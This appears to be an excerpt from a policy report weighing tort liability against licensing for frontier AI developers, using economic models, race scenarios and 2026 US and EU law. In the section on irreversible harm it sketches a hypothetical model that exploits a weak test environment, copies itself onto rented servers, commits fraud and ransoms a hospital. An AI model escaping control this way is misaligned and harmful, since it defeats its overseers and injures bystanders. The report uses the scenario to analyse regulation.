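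Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers, because the market does less to protect them. They point out that a pizza parlor would lose business if its pizzas poisoned people, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2bn in the quarter of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska to $23.6bn in the next. This is weak evidence, because revenue also depends on the price of oil, but motorists clearly did not desert the company. Polinsky and Shavell's article therefore gives little support to the view that liability is redundant for an AI-assisted attack on a hospital.

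Economists have tested the difference more systematically with share prices. They estimate a company's reputational loss by measuring how much value its shares lose relative to the rest of the market when news of an offense breaks, then subtracting what the company will have to pay in fines, damages and cleanup. If a company worth $10bn loses 2% of its value, or $200m, and will have to pay $180m, its estimated reputational loss is $20m.

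In 2005, Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly published a study of several hundred environmental violations by listed American companies between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell significantly, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so there was little or no reputational loss. By contrast, Karpoff and Lott had found in a 1993 study of more than a hundred cases of corporate fraud that legal penalties accounted for only a small part of the losses, and most of the rest was reputational.

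The likely explanation is that victims of corporate fraud are often customers, suppliers or investors, who can refuse to deal with the company again or insist on better terms. People who live downstream from a polluting factory usually do no business with it, so they can't punish it this way. The pollution study suggests that when a company harms strangers, most of the punishment comes from the law. But the penalties included regulators' fines as well as damages, so the study supports legal penalties in general and cannot show that lawsuits work better than fines.

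A large AI accident might damage a developer's reputation more than a chemical leak damages a manufacturer's, because customers could worry that the same model would harm them next. Investors also have more to lose, because they have paid mainly for future growth. Trout notes that OpenAI's valuation of $300bn in March 2025 was about 75 times its most recent annual revenue. An accident that made governments restrict its models could wipe out much of that value even if no customers left.

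For smaller accidents, the pollution study is probably a better guide. A developer whose model helps criminals attack one hospital may suffer a week of bad publicity and keep nearly all its customers. In the earlier example, the company would take a $50m precaution only if it expected to lose at least $5bn per accident. If customers and investors take little notice of harm to strangers, nearly all of that $5bn would have to come from legal penalties.

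### A reputation shared with rivals

Even a severe loss of reputation may deter too little if other companies bear much of it. Customers and politicians often judge an industry as a whole because they cannot tell which companies are careful. Trout's main example is nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, public and regulatory hostility slowed the growth of the entire American industry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had no part in the accident.

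Suppose a disaster at one of five AI developers would cost each of them $20bn in lost business. The industry would lose $100bn, but the company at fault would lose only a fifth of that. A precaution that reduces the chance of the disaster by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100m to the industry, but only $20m to the company that has to pay for it. If the precaution costs $50m, the company won't buy it, although the five companies combined would be better off if it did.

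The incentive is stronger when customers can tell developers apart. If all the customers of a careless company moved to its rivals, that company would suffer the whole loss and its rivals would gain. After an AI disaster, some customers might change developers and others might give up on AI. New laws would probably apply to every developer, however careful it had been.

Damages are better targeted, because a court makes the company at fault pay for the victims' injuries. But negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss, so the company's four rivals in the example could not usually sue for their lost $80bn.

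Companies that share a reputation have a reason to police each other. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators created an institute that inspects their plants, and they later linked it to an insurer they jointly own. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but he notes that it depended on a government regulator that could revoke licenses, and that the operators created the institute only after the accident. Frontier AI developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but he thinks it is very far from playing the same role. They compete much more directly than nuclear operators did, and they may worry that agreeing to slow down together would violate antitrust law.

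### The developers' own lives

The argument that liability is redundant seems most persuasive for the worst catastrophes. If AI killed everyone, its developers would die too, and no court could threaten them with anything worse.

Developers' stake in avoiding catastrophe is small when measured in money. A company of 5,000 has about one in 1.6 million of the world's people. In Weil's example, a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world costs humanity $80bn in expectation. At $10m a life, the expected cost to the company's 5,000 people is only $50,000, or $10 each, so they would have no selfish reason to give up their expected gain of $50bn.

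This arithmetic fails when the risk is large, because the $10m figure comes from small risks. If workers want an extra $100 to accept a 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed, then 100,000 such workers together want $10m for one expected death. That doesn't mean any of them would accept certain death for $10m. Multiplying $10m by a 10% chance of death gives $1m, but many people would refuse to take that chance for $1m, especially if the same event would kill their children. Developers who really believed that their next model had a 10% chance of killing everyone would therefore have a powerful reason to stop, regardless of the law.

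Some risks between these extremes would be terrible for humanity, but an individual might accept them. A 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, or $80tn if each life is valued at $10m. For one employee, it is roughly an American logger's risk of dying in a year of work. Someone who expected to become rich, or to help cure diseases, might well take it. Fear of death would deter this person too little, even if they understood the risk perfectly.

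The wish to survive also deters a developer less if a rival would build the same system anyway. A developer that stops gives up its profits, and its staff remain in nearly as much danger as before. If it thinks its rival is less careful, it may even decide that winning is safest. Suppose a company puts the risk of extinction at 5% if it wins and 8% if its rival does. Its leaders then improve their own chances of survival by hurrying, although everyone would be safer if both companies stopped.

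Some of the industry's leaders say they take the danger seriously. Trout reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10–25% in 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said the worst case is "lights out for all of us." Apart from temporary pauses, both companies have continued to build more powerful models despite their leaders' stated fears. Perhaps the two men do not fully believe what they say, or expect to reduce the risk before it becomes serious. They may also think that somebody less careful would take their place.

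Other developers think the danger is much smaller, and the least worried are the most likely to go ahead. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can occur even if everyone means well. Suppose five developers each judge independently whether a dangerous model is safe to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. Trout adds that young industries full of venture-backed startups tend to attract overconfident founders. People who found AI companies have usually bet their careers on the technology turning out well, so they are unlikely to be typical judges of its risks.

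As Filan pointed out to Weil, the same optimism weakens the threat of damages. Extinction would also leave no victims to sue, no court to hear them and no company to pay. Damages for extinction would therefore not deter even developers who had no fear of death, so their failure to deter doesn't show that fear of death already makes developers careful enough. Liability could help only by acting earlier, as Weil's punitive damages for smaller accidents are meant to do.

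Fear of death also gives developers no reason to prevent catastrophes they expect to survive. An AI-assisted attack that cut off electricity to a distant country for a month could kill a great many people without endangering anyone at the company responsible.

### What lawsuits bring to light

The redundancy argument assumes that developers would lose reputation even without lawsuits, but some of that loss may occur only because victims can sue. Before an American trial, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath. Some of this evidence becomes public, and journalists, investors and regulators can use it.

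Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a drug's side effects would have gone unnoticed without lawsuits, liability may be responsible for the fall in sales that follows. Graham similarly argued that publicity from lawsuits added to the pressure carmakers faced from customers.

The legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that the reputational harm from lawsuits should affect the choice between negligence and strict liability. To prove negligence, a victim has to show what the company knew and what it did about it, so the victim's lawyers look for emails, test results and warnings from staff. Under strict liability, they can often win without this evidence. Strict liability, which Weil prefers, might therefore make developers pay more in damages but do less harm to their reputations. The punitive damages he proposes would give lawyers some reason to seek internal documents, because a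 jury would need to know how dangerous the model looked when the company decided to release it.

Liability can also keep information hidden. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that had built its reactors, and damaging facts about both companies began to come out. According to Trout, other nuclear operators then pressed them to settle, which ended the disclosures. Ramakrishnan worries that even before anyone sues, the prospect of liability may discourage developers from looking for dangers or telling anyone about them, because a test that reveals a danger can later become evidence that the developer knew about it. This matters more for AI than for most products, because developers are often the only people who can discover what a new model can do.

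It is hard to say which effect is larger, and it probably varies by case. Lawsuits are likely to reveal more than they suppress when the injury is already public and the company keeps good records, as in a suicide after months of recorded chats. The opposite is likely when nobody has been hurt yet and the developer can choose not to run a test.

Publicity also helps some victims more than others. The environmental violations in Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's study had all been in the news, yet the companies suffered little reputational loss. News of harm to strangers may therefore have little effect unless it makes customers worry about their own safety or leads a regulator to act. Publicity from lawsuits probably matters most when the victims are users, who can switch to another developer.

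Which loss deters a developer most depends on who would be hurt and how badly:

| Type of harm | Lost customers and investors | Damages | Developers' own lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to users | Main deterrent when users can see the danger | Add most when harm is hidden, delayed or hard to trace | Little or no effect |
| Third-party harm the company can pay for | Usually a weak deterrent, and rivals may share the loss | Main deterrent, if victims can prove their case | Little or no effect |
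| Harm above the company's assets | Can cost the company its whole future, but no more than that | Deter only up to what the company can pay | Deter only if the catastrophe would probably reach the developers |
| Extinction | Adds nothing to the loss of life | No effect afterwards; can deter only through smaller accidents beforehand | Main deterrent, if leaders think the risk is large and that stopping would reduce it |

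## The case for licensing and direct regulation

People who put regulation first would keep lawsuits, which they think work tolerably well for ordinary injuries. But they think lawsuits work badly for the accidents that make frontier AI frightening.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, offers a way to test that view by comparing lawsuits with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He thinks societies have mostly chosen sensibly between the two, leaving typical accidents to the courts and directly regulating many activities that threaten health or the environment.

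### Shavell's four factors

Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand their risks better than the state does, because each company can choose precautions that suit its own circumstances. A regulator that knows less has to apply the same rule to very different companies. Weil thinks this is true of frontier AI, and Ramakrishnan agrees that developers know far more than regulators, courts or academic researchers. Weil would have a strong case if knowledge were the only factor.

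However, liability can only deter a company from taking risks it knows about. Nobody yet understands well how a model might escape human control, and the threat of paying damages has the least effect on the developers who worry least about that danger.

A regulator may also know things that a developer doesn't. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell considers a harm that depends partly on facts known only to the company and partly on facts known only to the regulator. With AI, the developer might know how it trained a model, while the government might know from its spies how hard a foreign state is trying to steal the model. If developers underestimate the threat of theft, a rule requiring them to guard their models better can correct the mistake.

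The case for regulation is stronger for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more in damages than it has. It is also stronger when developers are likely to escape a lawsuit. If a thief uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank password, she may never learn that AI was involved. If AI-written propaganda distorts an election, few of the millions of people wronged have an injury that a court would recognize.

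Victims who do sue need expert witnesses, who may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the independent specialists who test frontier models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and rely on their cooperation for access to the models. A regulator would have to hire from the same small group, but a law could give it access to the models without the developers' consent.

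Administrative cost usually favors liability, because courts spend money only on accidents that happen, whereas an agency has to pay its inspectors every year. But Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that only a small number of companies build frontier models, so the state could keep track of them without a massive expansion. An agency that cost $500m a year would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1tn catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points.

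Delaying a model's release could easily cost more than running the licensing agency. If the agency spent ten weeks examining a model that would have brought its users $100m of benefits a week, the delay would cost $1bn. That might be a reasonable price for avoiding a catastrophe, but it is a high price for avoiding occasional billing errors.

Shavell's factors therefore favor liability for some harms and licensing for others. When a chatbot injures a user, the user's family usually knows which company made it, and the company can pay damages, so a license adds little. The case for licensing rests on accidents that would bankrupt the developer or that nobody could trace to it.

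### Harm that cannot be undone

Some harms are also irreversible, which can make it worth waiting for more information. Suppose a new model would bring the public $10bn of benefits but has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would do $500bn of harm. The expected harm is $5bn, so releasing the model today is worth $5bn on average. Waiting a year would cost $2bn of the benefits, but by then better tests would reveal any such flaw. The developer would release the model only if it was sound, which has a 99% chance, so waiting is worth about $7.9bn on average. Waiting is therefore better, even though releasing today would do more good than harm on average.

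A year's delay would no longer be worthwhile if the mistake were reversible. If the developer could withdraw a flawed model after the first $10bn of harm, releasing the model today would be worth about $9.9bn.

This doesn't by itself show that liability fails, because a developer that earned the whole $10bn and expected to pay the whole $500bn would also choose to wait. But irreversible harm can keep growing until it exceeds the developer's assets, and then the developer no longer expects to pay for all of it. Courts also learn about a danger mainly from the injuries it has already caused, while a regulator can order tests before anyone is hurt.

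The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes industries more productive but might cause a disaster, after which some industries could not easily stop using it. People learn about the risk over time, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt it too quickly. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster technical progress can justify slower adoption, because a disaster would destroy more.

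The argument for delaying a release depends on learning something during the delay. Some dangers of AI may appear only when many people use it, and in that case a small, closely monitored release would reveal more than a ban.

A lawsuit can do less when the harm is irreversible, as it could be if an AI system copied itself beyond its developer's servers. Suppose a developer is testing a new model that finds a weakness in the test environment and copies itself to rented computers in several countries. The copies commit fraud to pay the rent and then rent more computers. One locks a hospital's records and demands a ransom.

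The hospital sues the developer and gets its money, but the copies are still running, and next month they rob somebody else. The court cannot usefully order the developer to stop them, because the developer no longer controls them.

Later victims would also have more trouble proving where the copies came from. The hospital might match the attacker to the developer's model and find the escape in the developer's logs. But two years later, criminals may have retrained some of the copies, and other companies' models may have escaped too. California's ban on blaming the AI's autonomy would help these victims only a little because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, the developer could still dispute causation and foreseeability. The developer would therefore become less likely to have to pay while the total harm kept rising.

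In this example, the developer probably could not pay for every theft by every copy, and the victims probably could not trace the copies. If both were possible, the prospect of paying would make the developer very careful to begin with, as a defender of liability could argue.

A regulator couldn't recall the copies either. It could only help before the escape, for instance by requiring the developer to show that its test environment was secure. This model was never released, so a license would have to cover training or internal use, not just public release, to prevent this kind of accident. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) stress in *Catastrophic Liability* that some of the gravest risks arise during development, and that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods without regulators seeing them.

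### Using liability and regulation together

Governments rarely have to choose only one tool, and Shavell's model shows how the two interact. Companies differ in the harm, H, that they could do. Each company knows its own H, but the regulator knows only how H varies across the industry. Under liability alone, a company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize

x + p(x) × q × min(H, A),

where q is again the chance that it has to pay and A is its assets. A more dangerous company spends more, up to the point where H exceeds A, but it spends too little if it might escape payment or couldn't pay in full.

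Under regulation alone, every company must meet the same standard, s. The best standard minimizes s + p(s)E(H), where E(H) is the average harm. Companies that pose little danger then spend too much, and very dangerous ones spend too little. With both regulation and liability, a company spends the larger of the amount the standard requires and the amount liability would have made it spend.

For example, suppose that each of two developers has a chance of an accident equal to $1m divided by its spending on care, so spending $10m leaves a 10% chance and spending $50m leaves a 2% chance. An accident would do $100m of harm if the safer developer caused it and $4.9bn if the more dangerous one did, and both could afford to pay for the harm. The combined cost of care and expected harm would be lowest, at $160m, if the safer developer spent $10m and the more dangerous one $70m. A regulator that couldn't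 tell them apart would require each to spend $50m on care.

| Policy | If developers pay for 64% of accidents | If developers pay for 10% of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | They spend $8m and $56m; total cost $164m | They spend $3m and $22m; total cost $278m |
| Regulation alone | They spend $50m each; total cost $200m | They spend $50m each; total cost $200m |
| Both | Standard of $10m; they spend $10m and $56m; total cost $163.5m | Standard of $50m; they spend $50m each; total cost $200m |

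If developers pay for 64% of accidents, the regulator can reduce its standard from $50m to $10m because fear of lawsuits already makes the more dangerous developer spend $56m. If they pay for only 10%, the regulator has to return the standard to $50m, and liability adds nothing because neither developer would spend more than that to avoid a lawsuit. Shavell proves that both outcomes can occur in general. Injuries to a chatbot's users probably resemble the 64% case, because the victims often know whom to sue, while a catastrophe probably resembles the 10% case or one in which developers pay for an even smaller share.

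In Shavell's model, companies pay for harm however careful they were. *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2007) explains that a regulator can achieve more with a modest standard under negligence. Suppose a court would consider the more dangerous developer careful if it spent $70m, and the developer expects to pay for 20% of the accidents it carelessly causes. If it spends $70m, it owes nothing for an accident. But if it spends only $31m, it expects to pay about $32m in damages, for a total of about $63m, so it prefers to be careless.

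Now suppose a regulator requires everyone to spend at least $55m. If the developer spends exactly that, its expected damages are about $18m and its total cost is $73m. It would rather spend the ideal amount, $70m, and avoid liability altogether, even though the regulator requires less. Any minimum above about $51m would have the same effect, so the regulator doesn't need to know the ideal precisely. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci add that it needn't enforce the minimum perfectly, because the threat of damages also gives companies a reason to comply.

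American law already combines regulation and liability in roughly this way. Most courts treat an unexcused breach of a relevant safety rule as negligence, but a company that obeyed the rule can still be found negligent if a reasonable company would have done more. Courts can also demand more than an industry's usual practice. In 1932, a court found that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, although tugboats commonly lacked one.

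The arrangement works less well if companies can't predict what a court will consider careful. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson showed in 1990, according to De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, that such uncertainty can lead companies to take too little care, which a clear regulatory minimum can correct. But the minimum should be lower than it would be without lawsuits, because a company that met an ideal standard might still fear that a court would mistakenly find it liable, and would take excessive care to avoid that. Both results are relevant to AI, since American courts have yet to decide what reasonable care means for a frontier developer.

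*Incentives to Innovate and Social Harm* (Immordino, Pagano and Polo, 2011) compares three policies for inventions that might turn out to be harmful: leaving companies alone, penalizing harm afterwards, and requiring authorization beforehand. Leaving companies alone is best when harm is unlikely, because the prospect of any intervention discourages research. As harm becomes more likely, penalties become worthwhile, and authorization can be best if the law cannot make the penalties large enough.

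In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough alone. If tests are cheap, combining mandatory testing with liability for harm to others comes close to the best possible result, even when developers can't pay for all of the harm. This supports using both, but good tests for the worst risks of frontier AI may be expensive or may not exist yet.

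### Why Ramakrishnan wants regulation first

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law should have a "subsidiary" role in governing frontier AI. If they had to choose between tort and regulation, they would probably choose regulation. In their view, lawsuits could fill the gap until legislatures passed safety rules, and would then give companies another reason to obey those rules, particularly where inspectors had trouble detecting a breach.

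Four months later, Ramakrishnan published an essay in the *Wall Street Journal* headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI." He argued that detailed government rules might be premature because people understood little about AI safety and no highly dangerous capabilities had appeared yet. In his 2026 article, he writes that people still understand little about AI safety, but that such capabilities are now emerging. He cites Anthropic's claim that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser.

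His change of mind is mostly about timing, since his earlier article with van der Merwe had already ranked regulation above tort. It also illustrates a problem with waiting to see dangerous capabilities before writing the rules, which works only if legislators can then act faster than developers.

Ramakrishnan's most distinctive argument is that liability discourages companies from investigating their own risks, because victims can use the results against them in court. Carmakers and chemical companies have the same incentive, but regulators can order them to test their products or report hazards. AI developers face much less regulatory pressure to do so. Strict liability wouldn't solve the problem, because evidence that a model caused harm would become even more costly to the company, and evidence of recklessness would still increase the damages. A legal duty to test would prevent companies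 from choosing not to investigate, although they could still choose easy tests unless somebody competent checked them.

His other main argument concerns harms that would bankrupt a developer. Liability deters these too little beforehand, and it could also make the company more reckless afterwards. Suppose an accident leaves a developer facing claims it cannot pay, with the trial three years away. It has little left to lose from a second accident, and a successful new model might earn enough to save it, so hurrying may be its best chance of survival.

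Legislatures could try to repair these incentives within tort law. Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they failed to look for harms or to hire independent auditors. Legislatures could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had not hired such auditors, or had omitted a precaution that a comparable rival was using. Personal liability would frighten directors who don't much mind corporate bankruptcy. But few people could pay more than a tiny fraction of what a catastrophe would cost, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough.

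He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to empower independent experts or officials to check that they do it properly. This needn't involve a license. He and Ball wrote in 2025 that AI regulation could range from disclosure rules to the intensive supervision that governments give nuclear power. The self-copying example supports something closer to nuclear supervision for the most dangerous work, because a company that has to publish its safety plan can still carry out a bad one, and the copies may have escaped before anyone notices.

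### Objections to a licensing authority

As Weil points out, a licensing authority would have to judge a model's danger before its release. A cautious authority would hold back some harmless models, and a lenient one would approve some dangerous ones.

An authority can, however, leave the design of precautions to the developer and require it to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear regulation already uses safety cases, and Kierans and colleagues see growing scope for adapting them to AI. The authority's experts would look for flaws in the argument, which takes less knowledge than writing it but still a great deal. They would also have to be willing to reject a weak argument from a powerful company.

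That is hard for officials who depend on the industry for information or hope to work in it one day. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts may be harder to influence because there are so many of them, spread across many states. But lobbyists have persuaded legislatures to limit lawsuits, so courts aren't fully protected from industry influence. Regulation can also become a matter of paperwork. Kierans and colleagues cite research suggesting that before the Fukushima accident, Japan's system of nuclear governance encouraged people to overlook awkward facts while formally complying with the rules. These problems are good reasons to keep lawsuits available when a regulator fails, but weaker reasons to have no regulator, because victims can't rely on lawsuits either when an accident can't be traced to a developer or bankrupts the developer responsible.

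Regulation may also be slow to adapt. Many rules for frontier AI apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Ball points out that such thresholds could miss the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. He would rather regulate the companies that build frontier models than the models themselves. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California frontier AI bill in 2024, he made a related objection that it focused on models' size without adequately considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

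A flexible law can reduce this problem. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, but the European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk if they have equivalent capabilities or impact. Courts are slow too, and the many claims that settle leave no ruling for other companies to follow.

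Rules may also protect the largest companies from competition. A $20m safety review is a minor expense for a company with $20bn of revenue, but it could ruin a startup with $10m. Legislators can exempt small companies, and few startups can afford to train a frontier model anyway. But Ball warns that as computing power becomes cheaper, a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply. Legislators would have to keep raising the threshold to prevent this.

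It is difficult to tell what large companies want from regulation. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported two audit laws that the state passed in September 2026 and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. OpenAI may be worried about the risks, or it may expect the rules to burden its smaller rivals more. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the same laws because it feared a patchwork of rules.

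A common rule helps a company that wants to be careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that one developer's carelessness weakens the others' reasons to be responsible. If every developer in a country had to complete the same tests, a careful company would not fall behind its rivals there by doing them, although rivals abroad might still gain an advantage.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

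Ball accepts that frontier developers need some oversight but doubts that a single government agency is best suited to provide it. Under Ball's plan, the government would authorize and supervise several private organizations. A developer could choose to have one of them check that it met a heightened standard of care, and in return would gain protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models.

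The private organizations would compete for developers' business and could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They might require a developer to watch for suspicious requests or let the government test new models before release. They could also pass safety information between companies that might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. The organizations might compete by offering easy standards, and Ball includes safeguards meant to prevent that.

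The plan works only if developers fear lawsuits. A company that expected misuse claims to cost it $20m a year would not spend $50m a year on certification to avoid them. The victims of the worst misuse may never learn which model the attacker used, so developers could have the least reason to join where certification would be most useful. Weil's proposals, which Ball dislikes, would make joining much more attractive.

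Developers who did join would have less reason to take precautions beyond those the certifier required. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such legal protections could freeze safety practices while people are still learning which ones work. But Ball's protection covers only misuse by customers, so it would not protect a developer whose model copied itself onto other computers during a test.

Kierans and colleagues suggest a different exchange, modeled on the American law that caps liability for nuclear accidents. Developers would get a cap on their liability if a federal body certified them. They would still be fully responsible for smaller accidents, but the cap would further weaken deterrence for the largest ones, so the certifier would have to be good at preventing those.

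California considered a plan much like Ball's in a state bill, SB 813. The law firm Pillsbury described the original version as a "certification shield" that would give certified developers a defense against certain civil claims. An early version required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise, according to the bill summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators then dropped that presumption, which was the plan's main incentive.

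The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says only that an audit performed to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI, and that failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a company liable. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says the audit clause is unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favor. That would change little, because courts already treat compliance with industry standards as evidence of care. An audit might also help the victim if it found a danger that the developer then ignored.

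### What the law requires in late 2026

As of October 2026, neither American nor EU law requires a developer to obtain a license before it trains or releases a frontier model. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, comes closest to a basic safety statute for frontier developers in the United States. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* summarizes the law as requiring certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report specified critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers don't need approval of their frameworks before they train or release a model.

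New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Ramakrishnan notes that both states' statutes require protocols against catastrophic harm, including harm caused when a model, acting on its own, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The self-copying model's frauds could therefore fall within these laws if they were large enough. But the developer would have written its own protocol, and no official would have had to approve its test environment.

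SB 813 also takes effect in January, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls its framework voluntary. The state will designate organizations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, but the law explicitly does not require any developer to hire one. Under a companion law, AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law from 2029 must register with the state and meet rules on independence. Developers will still not need official permission to build a frontier model.

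California may soon go further. Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward some of their deadlines and asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures. According to Mondaq, these include placing independent auditors inside frontier companies and requiring a government-verified "kill switch". Auditors might notice a badly secured test before it began, but a kill switch would help only while the developer still controlled every copy of the model.

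The EU has stronger powers. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with €20bn of turnover, the maximum is €600m. No one has to prove an injury, so the Commission can act before there are any victims. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but providers don't need its approval to release one.

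The US has no comparable federal statute. In late September 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory requirements, executives from the leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

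## What competition does to the incentive

So far, this report has treated race pressure as a fixed cost, such as the $40m of business that a developer expected to lose by releasing its model a few weeks late. In a real race, that cost depends on what rivals do, which each developer has to guess. Damages can then deter developers much less than they would deter a single company, even if courts work perfectly.

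### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies are racing to build a new kind of model, and the first to finish will earn $100bn. Each must decide whether to go fast or be careful. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it wins 80% of the time. A fast winner has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a careful winner 0.5%. The winner pays for any disaster it causes, while the loser earns and pays nothing. The public gains nothing from getting the model sooner.

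If a disaster would do $1tn of harm and the winner could pay for all of it, a fast winner would expect to pay $20bn in damages and keep $80bn. A careful winner would expect to pay $5bn and keep $95bn. Multiplying these sums by the chance of winning gives a company's expected profit:

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | $47.5bn | $19bn |
| Company goes fast | $64bn | $40bn |

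Going fast is more profitable for each company whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and expect $40bn each, although each would expect $47.5bn if both were careful. The chance of a disaster is 2% instead of 0.5%, which adds $15bn of expected harm and benefits nobody.

A company with no rival would earn the $100bn at either speed, so even modest damages would be enough to make it careful. If it has a careful rival, the company can raise its chance of winning by 30 percentage points by going fast, which is worth $30bn and adds only $13.5bn to the damages it expects to pay. The $30bn comes out of the rival's expected earnings, so it is no gain to society. Liability makes the company pay for harm to outsiders, but not for what it takes from its rival.

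Larger damages can outweigh that gain. If the winner had to pay more than about $3.3tn for a disaster, each company would be careful whatever the other did. Between about $2.2tn and $3.3tn, each does best by matching the other. At $2.5tn, two careful companies expect about $44bn each, and either would expect only $40bn if it sped up alone. Two fast companies expect $25bn each, and either would expect only $17.5bn if it slowed down alone. Damages in this range could therefore end the race if each company could check that the other was being careful, but they might change nothing if the companies distrusted each other.

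To be sure of stopping a race toward a $1tn disaster, courts would therefore have to award about 3.3 times the harm, even if no injurer ever escaped payment.

The multiple depends heavily on how much speed improves a company's chances of winning. If a fast company beat a careful one only 55% of the time, damages of about $650bn would make both companies careful, so ordinary compensation for a $1tn disaster would be enough.

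A negligence rule would do slightly better than strict liability if courts treated going fast as careless. A developer that won the race carefully would then owe nothing, which makes caution more attractive, and the damages needed to guarantee caution would fall from $3.3tn to $3tn. Weil doubts that courts would be willing to blame a company for its speed, but Ramakrishnan thinks they could.

Damages also stop deterring companies from going fast when they exceed what a company can pay. Suppose a disaster would do $5tn of harm. If the winner could pay for all of it, a fast winner would expect to lose its entire $100bn, so both companies would be careful. If the winner could pay only $200bn, a fast winner would expect to pay $4bn and a careful one $1bn. Both companies would go fast again and expect $48bn each, while exposing the public to $100bn of expected harm.

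A rule that forced both companies to be careful would stop the race at any level of damages, and the companies might welcome it. With damages of $1tn, each would expect to earn $7.5bn more under the rule than in the race. With no damages, each would expect to earn $50bn either way and would have no financial reason to support the rule. Liability that is too weak to stop a race may therefore still give companies a reason to ask for regulation.

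The example leaves out what the public might gain from speed. If the new model could cure a disease, a rule that slowed both companies might do more harm than good by delaying the cure.

### When competition makes companies more careful

In some markets, competition does not reduce care. Suppose delivery companies pay in full for the accidents their drivers cause, and a $1 precaution on each delivery saves $1.50 in expected damages. A company that skips the precaution spends 50 cents more per delivery, on average, than rivals that take it, so it loses business to them. In the standard model, the level of care that minimizes x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is the same however many rivals a company has.

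That result holds only if companies pay for the harm they do. If injured pedestrians recovered only half their losses, the $1 precaution would save a company just 75 cents in damages, and any company that took it would be at a disadvantage against competitors that didn't. A monopolist could still afford to take the precaution out of decency, but a company in a price war might not survive the extra cost.

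The result also assumes that companies pay for care on each delivery, but safety research costs the same however many customers a company has. Suppose $10m of research would save $1 in accident costs on every unit of a product. A monopolist selling 20 million units would pay for it, but ten rivals selling two million units each would not, unless they shared the cost. Rivals may also copy one another's research without paying. Trout includes these fixed costs and spillovers, along with first-mover advantages, among the ways competition can distort a company's incentives.

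*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how competition affects efforts to prevent everyday AI errors, such as toxic answers or unqualified legal advice. One developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The businesses lose money when the chatbot makes a harmful mistake, and both they and the developer can reduce these mistakes by collecting more safety training data.

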